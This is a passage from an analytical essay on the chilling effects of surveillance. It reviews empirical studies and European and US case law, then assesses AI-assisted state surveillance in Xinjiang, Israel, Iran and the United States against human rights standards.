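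Some of the missing readers may have looked for the information elsewhere. A 2020 study by Rosso and colleagues found that use of DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track people, rose sharply from June 2013. Someone who switches search engines has reacted to surveillance but has not stopped looking for the information.

The NSA had run its programmes for years before June 2013, but the change in traffic followed the news about them, so people seem to respond to what they know or suspect about surveillance. A secret programme may deter nobody until someone reveals it, and people may get used to it once news coverage declines.

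### Reminders of surveillance in experiments

In an experiment, researchers can separate the effect of surveillance from that of other news by randomly choosing which participants to remind of surveillance. In a 2016 study, the communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded some of 255 participants that the NSA monitored the internet. She then showed them all an invented Facebook post about US air strikes and asked whether they would comment on it or share it. The reminder made people less willing to do so mainly if they thought that most others disagreed with them and also accepted surveillance as necessary. Stoycheff measured what people said they would do, which may differ from what they do.

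The most thorough recent experiment appears in Festic, Büchi and colleagues' *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, published in 2026. It followed 827 internet users in German-speaking Switzerland for six weeks in 2023. Every three days, each person read a notification and a short news article on a sensitive subject. In a randomly selected 70 per cent of cases, both mentioned the collection of personal data. For example, one ordinary article covered abortion bans in US states, while the surveillance version described women deleting period-tracking apps for fear that the authorities would use the data. Participants thought the study was about news consumption.

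After reading about surveillance, people felt less comfortable in three ways:

- Their comfort with sharing an opinion online fell by 0.17 points on a five-point scale.
- The odds that they would search for sensitive information and paste in what they found fell by 13 per cent. For someone with a 60 per cent chance of doing so, that means a fall to about 57 per cent.
- The odds that they would answer a personal question, such as whether they had been vaccinated against Covid, fell by 23 per cent.

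These effects are small and seem to have been mostly temporary. People who happened to receive more surveillance articles over the six weeks were somewhat less comfortable searching than those who received fewer, but they did not differ significantly in sharing opinions or disclosing information. The effect varied from person to person, and a few participants became more willing to speak. There was no consistent evidence that women, older people or people with less education reacted more strongly.

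The design has a weakness because the two versions of an article told different stories. Reading about women who delete an app gives people a specific danger to consider and an example to follow. The surveillance versions raised participants' sense of being watched by only 0.04 points on a five-point scale, much less than the fall in their comfort with sharing opinions, so something else in the articles may have contributed. On the other hand, Festic and colleagues point out that everyone in the study already lived with constant data collection. The experiment measured only the effect of one more reminder. In follow-up discussions, some participants also said they were more guarded in everyday life than in a study run by a university they trusted.

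### Studies with mixed or no effects

Festic and colleagues also list earlier work, which has produced mixed results. It includes a second experiment by Stoycheff and studies by Strycharz and Segijn, Stubenvoll and Binder, Oz and Yanik, and Mak and colleagues.

| Study | Sample | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stoycheff (2023) | 540 people in the United States | Website notices about tracking or about content moderation | Both caused negative feelings, but only the tracking notice led to a chilling effect |
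| Strycharz and Segijn (2024) | 536 people in an experiment and 334 in a survey, in the United States and the Netherlands | Ways of collecting data for advertising | The effect depended on the method and was more common in the United States |
| Stubenvoll and Binder (2024) | 500 students in Austria, mostly women | Teaching people about data collection and privacy | No significant effect on behaviour |
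| Oz and Yanik (2024) | 484 Turkish users of X | Belief that the government was watching | People who perceived more surveillance were less willing to speak out |
| Mak and colleagues (2024) | 504 people in Hong Kong, surveyed twice | Political activity on Facebook before and after the national security law | No direct effect on expression |

The Hong Kong result is surprising, since the authorities there have imprisoned people for political speech. Opponents of the government feared the law more than others did, but they responded by protecting their privacy more carefully, and they were more politically active. Fear may therefore change how people speak without silencing them. But the most frightened people may have declined to answer a survey about politics, in which case the study would have missed those most likely to have been silenced.

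Surveys that ask people directly tend to produce much larger numbers. In a 2020 survey of 1,202 Swiss internet users, between 20 and 45 per cent reported holding back, depending on the activity. These answers are weak evidence of how much behaviour changed, because people are poor judges of what they would have done otherwise, and "I hold back" can mean deleting one post or posting nothing for a year.

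Sceptics have long questioned the evidence for chilling effects, as Penney acknowledges in *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online* (2017). His survey asked people to imagine several kinds of threat, and 75 per cent said they would be less likely to write about certain topics after receiving a personal legal threat over something they had posted (Penney, *Whose Speech Is Chilled by Surveillance?*, Slate, 2017). He also found that people who knew more about the NSA stories were more likely to be chilled by surveillance. This knowledge may have made them cautious, or they may have followed the stories more closely because they were already cautious.

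### Activists in Zimbabwe and Uganda

Interviews are better than surveys at showing what people do when they are afraid. Murray and colleagues interviewed 12 people in Zimbabwe and 32 in Uganda, including opposition politicians, journalists and human rights defenders. They chose people who had been under state surveillance or strongly suspected that they had.

Many interviewees censored themselves. A Zimbabwean artist turned down well-paid work for fear of clashing with the authorities. A Ugandan said television owners had persuaded him to tone down his criticism, so he now had to "talk in parables". People also avoided anyone they believed the state was watching. Because activists suspected informers among their colleagues, some held small demonstrations with trusted friends instead of planning large ones. The title of the companion paper on Zimbabwe, *'I started seeing shadows everywhere'*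 (Stevens, Fussey and Murray, 2023), comes from an activist who had begun leaving bars without saying goodbye to his friends.

The sample cannot show how common these effects are, because everyone in it had reason to think that the state was watching. It could also understate the harm, since people who had given up politics altogether were unlikely to be interviewed. The interviews also cannot separate the effects of digital surveillance from those of informers, arrests and torture. Some interviewees feared that they would disappear if they spoke out, a fear that a Swiss internet user reading about a health app does not share.

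Murray and colleagues do not consider the setting a limitation, arguing that people react to the fear of consequences wherever they live, though to different degrees. They cite British research on anti-fracking protests, which found that police filming deterred some local people from supporting a protest camp, and that some sympathisers stopped letting protesters use their land after the police contacted them. This makes it plausible that the same mechanism operates in democracies, but gives no reason to think it is equally strong there.

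### The special rapporteur's report of 2026

Gina Romero, the UN special rapporteur on freedom of assembly and association, has since gathered similar evidence on a much larger scale. Her report, published on 21 April 2026, draws on a global study she wrote with Fussey and Murray. They consulted human rights defenders, activists, journalists and public defenders (Ghosh, 2026, *On the State's Radar*). The study covers 84 states and other entities with different political systems (Romero, 2026, *Constant Digital Monitoring Is Quieting Public Voices Worldwide*).

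In *The Quiet Erosion of Collective Action Under Digital Surveillance* (2026), Romero found that monitoring lets governments see protests being planned, and that people keep a low profile in response. Organisations soften their language and limit contact with each other for fear of guilt by association. Potential whistleblowers become reluctant to talk. Some groups pay salaries in cryptocurrency or travel long distances for sensitive meetings, which is especially hard for small and rural groups. Some have deleted their websites and archives to protect staff, and groups that withdraw from public view can lose donors.

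The report recommends strict prohibitions on several practices, which University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *UN Special Rapporteur Report* summarises:

- highly invasive spyware
- mass surveillance
- indiscriminate use of biometric and facial recognition technologies
- predictive policing
- social scoring
- the militarisation of surveillance in civilian contexts.

The call to prohibit predictive policing is much broader than the EU AI Act's ban on crime prediction. Romero also wants states to require prior authorisation and judicial oversight for surveillance, and she urges the UN to adopt binding standards. Her recommendations are soft law. The EU's statement to the Human Rights Council, *HRC62* (2026), welcomed the report but referred to the chilling effects of "arbitrary and unlawful surveillance", which leaves the same loophole as the General Assembly's resolutions.

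A consultation of this kind has no comparison group, and people whom surveillance has harmed have more reason to take part. It is good evidence that the harm occurs in many countries but weak evidence of how often. The practical findings are probably the most useful to a court because an organisation can document them, for example by producing its security bills or showing that it took down an archive. Nobody can check whether an activist would have spoken more freely without surveillance.

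### Separating AI from other surveillance

Very little of this research isolates the effect of AI. Murray and colleagues think it untenable to separate the effect of one technique, because states combine cameras, phone data, informers and ordinary police work. Romero asks governments and companies to assess the whole "surveillance ecosystem" and to move beyond a simple model of cause and effect. That is sensible for a government reviewing all its surveillance, but a judge deciding whether a police force may add face recognition to its existing cameras still needs to know what the addition changes.

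Survey evidence suggests that facial recognition could deter a sizeable minority of people from attending events. In a 2019 survey for the London Policing Ethics Panel, more than a third of Londoners aged 16 to 24 said they would stay away from events where the police used live facial recognition. But respondents were predicting how they would react to an unfamiliar technology, and the Metropolitan Police has since used it hundreds of times. The force could now test whether people do stay away by comparing visitor numbers at the same street market on similar days with and without announced cameras.

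There is a good argument that AI makes deterrence worse. A protester in a crowd could once assume that nobody would identify her from a photograph, but software has made that assumption unsafe. The size of the effect will depend on what people believe about the system as well as what it does. Warning signs and published rules help a police force meet the legality requirement, but they also remind people of the cameras. Clear limits might reassure people instead, if they trust the police to follow them. In the Austrian experiment, teaching students about data collection did not make them more inhibited, but learning about online privacy is very different from facing the police at a protest.

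### How courts treat deterrence

European courts often presume that surveillance deters lawful behaviour. In *Klass*, the European Court of Human Rights reasoned that a law permitting secret surveillance creates a "menace of surveillance" for everyone it could apply to, which is itself an interference with their rights. The applicants did not have to show that they had changed their behaviour. The court later tightened this rule in *Roman Zakharov*, requiring applicants to show that they are potentially at risk of surveillance if their country offers effective remedies.

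In *Segerstedt-Wiberg v. Sweden* (2006), five people complained about files that the Swedish security police held on them. They gave no specific evidence that the files had hindered their political activities, but the court held that storing data about someone's political opinions without justification automatically violates freedom of expression and association. It found such violations for four of the five. The court also accepted in *Glukhin*, without behavioural evidence, that face recognition could discourage protest.

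The EU Court of Justice took a similar view in *Digital Rights Ireland*, saying that keeping everyone's communications data was likely to make people feel they were under constant surveillance.

US courts require much more from people who challenge surveillance. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to the army's monitoring of civilian political activity because a "subjective 'chill'" was not a specific enough injury. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged Section 702. Some had travelled abroad to speak to contacts in person because they feared interception. The court held by five votes to four that they could not bring the case, because they could not prove that the government would intercept their messages, and they had chosen to spend the money on travel. Both rulings were about who may sue, so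 the court did not decide how heavily deterrence should count against the surveillance.

English judges in *Thompson and Carlo* approved a policy that makes police officers consider, before their cameras are switched on, whether the cameras might discourage people from protesting. But without data, an officer can only guess whether they will.

The evidence supports the European presumption better than the American demand for proof. Penney could detect a change across millions of page views, but no single reader could have proved that she would otherwise have opened the article on dirty bombs. If every applicant must prove her own deterrence, courts will miss a real effect that is visible only in large numbers. Courts should use the presumption mainly to decide whether to hear a complaint and count deterrence as a harm. The presumption does not establish how serious the harm is, and the small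 effects in the Swiss experiment are a reason not to treat every camera as a grave threat to democracy.

The weight given to a deterrent effect should depend on what people have reason to fear and what they are likely to give up. It should be far greater for cameras at a protest in a country that arrests protesters than for a number-plate check on a motorway. If a system operates near political meetings, clinics or places of worship, the state should have to produce evidence of how the system affects attendance, because the state controls when and where it runs and can collect that evidence most easily.

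## Documented national systems measured against the test

Many of the surveillance systems that human rights groups criticise most have never come before a court that applies the five questions. Most of what is known about them comes from leaked files, former insiders and UN investigators. This evidence can show what a system collects and what officials do to people afterwards, but seldom how accurate the software is. Any assessment of the systems in China, Israel, Iran and the United States must therefore rely partly on rulings about other states.

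### Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform

In early 2018 researchers obtained a copy of an app that police were using in Xinjiang, a region of north-western China with about 26 million people. The app connects officers to the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which combines data about residents and tells officials whom to investigate. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* describes how the Berlin security company Cure53 reverse engineered the app. Without a password or a connection to the platform's servers, the researchers could reconstruct many of the forms that officers fill in, but the central system remained "largely a black box".

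Officers use the app to record details such as a person's height, blood type, car colour and political affiliation, which the platform links to the person's identity number. The platform also draws on face recognition cameras, checkpoints, devices that detect nearby phones, and data on electricity use and visits to petrol stations. It flags people who use a phone registered to someone else, use more electricity than "normal" or leave their home area without permission. The app labels 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp. Officials also treat habitually avoiding the front door and some peaceful religious acts, such as donating to a mosque, as suspicious.

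Much of this seems to involve very little AI. Human Rights Watch found that the platform mostly applies simple rules, such as investigating a driver who is not the car's registered owner, but could not establish how far the central system uses anything more advanced. The EU court's objection to self-learning software would largely not apply to such rules, because people set them in advance and any officer can understand them. But they can still lead police to investigate people without good reason to suspect them.

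The authorities visit and question people who are flagged. They then bar some from traveling and send others to "political education" camps without trial or access to a lawyer. Human Rights Watch cited estimates that the camps held up to one million people. The app's categories are well documented, but nobody outside the government knows what share of flags led to detention.

The UN human rights office (OHCHR, 2022) reached similar but more cautious conclusions. It interviewed 40 people, of whom 26 said they had been detained or had worked in facilities in the region. It also used leaked police files, though never as the only source for a finding. The evidence suggested that the authorities could automatically flag people for downloading Islamic material or contacting someone abroad, and might then detain them.

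China's government says that it is fighting terrorism, separatism and extremism, and that Xinjiang has had no terrorist incident since 2016. The threat was real, since attackers had bombed a market in the regional capital in 2014. But a fall in attacks does not show that monitoring everyone's electricity use caused it. China also replied that the UN assessment "distorts China's laws and policies" (WorldECR, 2022).

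The platform fails the legality requirement whether or not Chinese law permits it. Human Rights Watch thinks that many of the practices, perhaps all, break Chinese law. OHCHR thinks that the counter-terrorism laws support the system, but only because they give the police sweeping powers with limited independent oversight. A former resident told Human Rights Watch that police had plugged his phone into a device at the roadside. People could hardly adjust their behaviour to comply with the rules because, he said, they did not know which apps or web pages were forbidden.

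Part of the system also lacks a legitimate aim. OHCHR stated, in discussing Xinjiang's restrictions on Islam, that combating "religious extremism" cannot in itself be a legitimate aim because the term is so broad and vague. The same objection applies to flagging people for ordinary religious practice. Preventing bombings is a legitimate aim, but the flags for electricity use and new phone numbers would fail the necessity test because they have so little to do with it.

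China has signed but not ratified the ICCPR, so OHCHR also relied on other obligations. As a signatory, China must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and it is a full party to the UN convention against racial discrimination. OHCHR judged that the authorities' focus on Uyghurs and other mainly Muslim minorities was likely to be discriminatory in intent or effect, even though the platform collects data on everyone in Xinjiang and most of its flags do not mention ethnicity or religion. The legal case against China therefore has a treaty basis that does not depend on Article 17 of the ICCPR.

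The app dates from November 2017 and the UN assessment from August 2022, so neither can show whether the platform still works the same way in 2026.

### Israel's store of Palestinian phone calls

In August 2025, three news organisations reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* relies on 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and on internal Microsoft documents leaked to the Guardian. The unit had previously stored the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, but now aimed to store "a million calls an hour" from the Palestinian population. Arab News' *Israel’s Unit 8200 used Microsoft cloud* puts that population at about 3 million in the West Bank and 2.3 million in Gaza.

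The leaked documents suggest that by July 2025 Microsoft's Dutch servers held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. Other army units buy storage from Microsoft, so it is unclear how much of this data was intercepted calls.

The clearest evidence of automated scoring concerns text messages. +972 Magazine reported that Unit 8200 developed a system called "noisy message", which collects Palestinians' texts and rates how dangerous each one is. This is the closest documented parallel to the hypothetical agency that scores ten million messages a day. Much less is publicly known about how software analyses the recorded calls.

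Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan air strikes in Gaza, and that they often served as a basis for arrests in the West Bank. One officer said that when the army wanted to arrest someone without a good enough reason, the store was "where they find the excuse". Several others insisted that it had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. All of these claims come from anonymous insiders, and outsiders cannot check them. The army said it acted in accordance with international law to counter terrorism. After publication, it denied to +972 Magazine that it was working, or had worked, with Microsoft to store or process data.

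Microsoft's findings are hard to reconcile with that denial. On 25 September 2025, its president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the defence ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft therefore disabled certain services to a unit within the ministry. But it had examined only its business records, not the ministry's files, so it did not establish what the recordings contained or what the army did with them.

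The withdrawal probably did not end the surveillance. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDFs access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* quotes the Guardian's report that the unit appeared to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Neither Amazon nor the army responded to the Guardian's request for comment.

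Microsoft still supplies the ministry with software, cloud storage and AI services, including translation. In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, the company also promises a new channel for employees' concerns and better checks before it signs national security contracts. In *Microsoft should avoid contributing to rights abuses* (2025), Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International, Access Now and others had asked the company to go further and end all business that contributes to grave abuses by Israeli authorities.

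Microsoft's terms already banned mass surveillance of civilians, but its promise not to look at customers' content made the ban hard to enforce. Smith acknowledged that the journalists' sources had information the company could not obtain. According to IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, the company acted because of external journalism and the legal review that followed, not because of complaints from its staff. A cloud provider that wants to enforce such a ban without looking at customers' content needs to ask more questions before it sells the storage.

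Israel's stated aim is legitimate. The project grew out of a wave of stabbings and car attacks in 2015, many by teenagers unknown to the security services. The older store of suspects' calls was less intrusive, but Israel could reply that it would have missed these attackers. The European Court of Human Rights accepted much the same argument for bulk interception.

However, the court accepted it only for states with end-to-end safeguards. Neither the investigation nor the army's replies identify a public law that specifies who may search the recordings, for what purposes, and how long the army may keep them. Unit 8200 reportedly sought to keep the calls of a whole population, which is closer to the Russian storage law that the court condemned in *Podchasov* than to GCHQ's brief storage. On the reported facts, the Israeli system would very probably fail on legality and proportionality. If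 officers search the recordings for excuses to arrest people, those searches also lack a legitimate aim.

### Which law applies under occupation and in war

The ICCPR binds Israel, but the European Convention does not. Israel maintains that the ICCPR does not apply in the West Bank or Gaza, a position the International Court of Justice rejected in advisory opinions in 2004 and 2024. When Israel ratified the ICCPR in 1991, it declared an emergency exception to the right to liberty but not to the right to privacy.

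The law of occupation gives Israel a better argument. An occupying power must maintain public order, and Article 27 of the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 lets it take measures of control and security that are necessary as a result of the war. These rules support some surveillance of people who may attack soldiers or civilians, but Israel must still show that keeping everyone's calls is necessary.

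An air strike is judged by a different test from the surveillance used to locate its target, so either could be lawful when the other is not. In 1996 the International Court of Justice held that the law of armed conflict determines whether a killing in hostilities is arbitrary. Under that law, "proportionality" means that the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage, which is a different comparison from the one in privacy law.

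Privacy International's *Time to address the human rights implications of AI* (2026) argues that human rights law applies in war as well as in peace, a position the International Court of Justice supports. It calls on states to demonstrate legality, necessity, proportionality and independent oversight for every military AI system, and not to use "national security" as a blanket excuse. The full test is harder to apply on a battlefield, where no judge can approve each interception in advance, but storing civilians' calls for years is not urgent.

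### Iran's enforcement of the headscarf law

Women in Iran must cover their hair in public. Protests against this rule and the government spread across the country in September 2022, after a young woman, Mahsa Amini, died in the custody of the morality police. The UN Human Rights Council then appointed a Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, which reported in March 2025 that the authorities were increasingly using electronic surveillance.

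The investigators obtained a copy of Nazer, an app that Iranian police offer for reporting uncovered women in vehicles. According to *Iran turns to tech to crush dissent*, only people vetted by the authorities can use it, and an update extended it to women in ambulances, taxis and public transport. Users can enter the place, date, time and number plate (AccessWDUN, 2025). The authorities have also confiscated women's vehicles over alleged violations.

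The authorities also monitor women directly. In April 2024 they flew drones over Tehran and southern Iran to check compliance with headscarf rules. The Journal's *Iran increasingly electronically surveils women looking for headscarf violations, UN report warns* describes face recognition at the entrance gate of Amirkabir University in Tehran. According to the article, investigators believe that cameras on major roads are also used to look for violations, but this is less certain.

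Investigators from the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran have never been allowed into the country. Their *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026) records that the government answered 12 of their 44 requests for information and did not supply the underlying records. The investigators use a standard of "reasonable grounds to believe", which is lower than the proof a criminal court requires. Iran's mission to the UN did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the 2025 findings, but the basic facts are hard to dispute because the police offer the app.

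Iran's dress code has a statutory basis, because the penal code punishes women who appear in public without the required covering. Iran could also cite the protection of public morals, an aim for which the ICCPR lets states restrict the outward practice of religion. But under the Human Rights Committee's General Comment 22 (1993), states cannot base such restrictions on the morals of a single tradition. Iran, a party to the ICCPR, imposes one religious tradition's dress code on all women, whatever they believe.

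European states regulate women's dress too, but European case law gives Iran very little support. In *S.A.S. v. France* (2014), the European Court of Human Rights upheld a French ban on covering the face in public, accepting that it protected the conditions for "living together". That ruling concerned hiding the face and did not let a state compel religious dress. The Human Rights Committee disagreed with the court four years later in *Yaker v. France*, finding that the same ban violated a woman's freedom of religion. The Committee's position is consistent, because it protects both women who want to cover themselves and women who don't.

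Iran's headscarf surveillance fails the legitimate aim requirement and discriminates against women. Sara Hossain, who chairs the UN mission, noted that many countries use face recognition, but she found it "unusual and extraordinary" to use it to monitor what a woman wears. Better cameras would only make the violation more effective, and a judge's warrant for each search would not make it lawful.

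### US monitoring of foreign students and migrants

The United States has required most visa applicants to list their social media accounts since 2019. In March 2025 the news outlet Axios reported that the State Department would use AI to review tens of thousands of student visa holders' accounts for apparent support for Hamas or other designated terrorist groups. In June the department told student visa applicants to make their profiles public.

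It is unclear how much of the review AI performs. In a lawsuit brought by two academic associations over the deportation of pro-Palestinian students and scholars, an immigration official testified that analysts had compiled reports on protesters. Many of the names came from Canary Mission, a website that profiles critics of Israel. Analysts can collect names from a website without AI, so the testimony proves that the government monitored speech but not that software chose the targets.

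In 2025 immigration officers detained Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student at Tufts University, for more than six weeks after the government revoked her visa. She had co-written an article in the student newspaper criticising the university's response to the war in Gaza. The government argues that visas are a privilege and that it may exclude supporters of terrorism. It has also relied on a statute that allows deportation when the secretary of state believes that someone's presence would seriously harm US foreign policy.

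In September 2025 Judge William Young, sitting in Boston, ruled in the associations' case that officials had violated the First Amendment by targeting non-citizens for their political speech. In January 2026 he limited the remedy to the associations' members. Three trade unions brought a separate case in October 2025 against the online monitoring itself. They alleged that the government was using automated tools to find views it disliked, and that union members had become afraid to post.

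Keeping out people who plan attacks is a legitimate aim, but punishing someone for criticising a war is not. The same search can serve either aim, so a lot depends on what officials tell the software to find and what they do with the results. The Covenant gives nobody a right to enter a foreign country, but it protects students who are already in the United States, even under the narrow US reading.

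Immigration enforcement inside the country instead raises questions about how broadly surveillance applies. In April 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) gave Palantir a contract worth about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a data platform that helps officials choose whom to deport and track who has left. ICE officers also use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to scan people's faces and compare them with government photographs. According to a government document obtained by the news site 404 Media, people cannot refuse a scan, and the authorities keep the photographs for 15 years, including those of US citizens. Illinois and Chicago challenged the app's use as part of a wider lawsuit in January 2026.

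An officer who has good reason to suspect a man of ignoring a deportation order may need to confirm his identity. But once a scan has confirmed a citizen's identity, keeping her photograph for 15 years does nothing for immigration control. Under *S. and Marper*, a European court would probably find such retention disproportionate. The officer also chooses whom to scan, which is the kind of discretion English judges rejected in *Bridges*.

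Privacy International's *The ‘Authoritarian Use of Technology’* (2026) includes ICE in its chapter on spyware, alongside agencies in Egypt, Mexico and Saudi Arabia. Its chapter on face recognition covers Britain, Brazil and Israel. The grouping is provocative, but it fits the legal test, which depends on what a state does to people and why, whether or not it holds elections.

### The four countries compared

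The US programmes need separate rows because their aims differ.

| System | Aim | Legal basis | Breadth | Consequence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xinjiang platform | Counter-terrorism, but also control of religion and daily life | Vague and sweeping security laws | Apparently everyone in the region | Questioning, travel limits, detention without trial | No independent court |
| Israeli call storage | Preventing attacks; allegedly also finding excuses for arrests | No public rules identified | Millions of Palestinians | Arrests and, according to insiders, air strikes | Hard to seek, because people do not know what the army holds |
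| Iranian headscarf enforcement | Compelling religious dress | Penal code | Women in public places and vehicles | Confiscated vehicles and punishment | Investigators found "chronic impunity" |
| US review of social media | Excluding supporters of terrorism; a judge found that officials targeted lawful speech | Broad immigration and foreign policy powers | Student visa holders and applicants | Loss of visa, detention, deportation | Courts, but the remedy in the main case was narrow |
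| US immigration enforcement | Finding people who may be deported | General immigration powers | Anyone an officer scans, including citizens | Arrest and deportation | Courts |

The most reliable evidence of a system's aim is what triggers a flag. In Iran the trigger is a woman's uncovered hair, which leaves little doubt about the aim. Governments elsewhere can state a legitimate aim while also pursuing a forbidden one. When the European Court of Human Rights considered mixed motives in *Merabishvili v. Georgia* (2017), a case about the detention of a former prime minister, it asked which purpose was predominant. On that approach, Human Rights Watch's finding that fighting genuine terrorism is not a central goal of the Xinjiang platform would matter more than the government's description of the platform.

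European judges rarely find that the aim of a surveillance measure is itself illegitimate. Hidden motives are difficult to prove, and a court can usually reach the same result by finding the measure unnecessary, as the European Court of Human Rights did when Russia tracked Nikolay Glukhin through the Moscow metro. But a government that loses on necessity can try again with better evidence or a narrower system, whereas evidence that a system works cannot justify an illegitimate aim.

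AI affects the scale of the surveillance more than it affects these verdicts. In Xinjiang, officials still have to knock on doors to follow up on flags, and one official said colleagues had worked until their eyes were "tired and reddened". Nazer depends on informers, and the US analysts started from a list that somebody else had compiled. Language models and better face recognition could remove much of this labour, which would let a government question, rate or identify many more people for the same money.

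The systems that fail because they are too broad could be narrowed and still serve their purpose. Israel could go back to storing only suspects' calls, under published rules and independent supervision, and ICE could delete the photographs of people it has no reason to pursue. The State Department could limit its searches to threats and support for violence, and let students contest what it finds. Iran would have to stop looking for uncovered women altogether, because that purpose itself fails the test.
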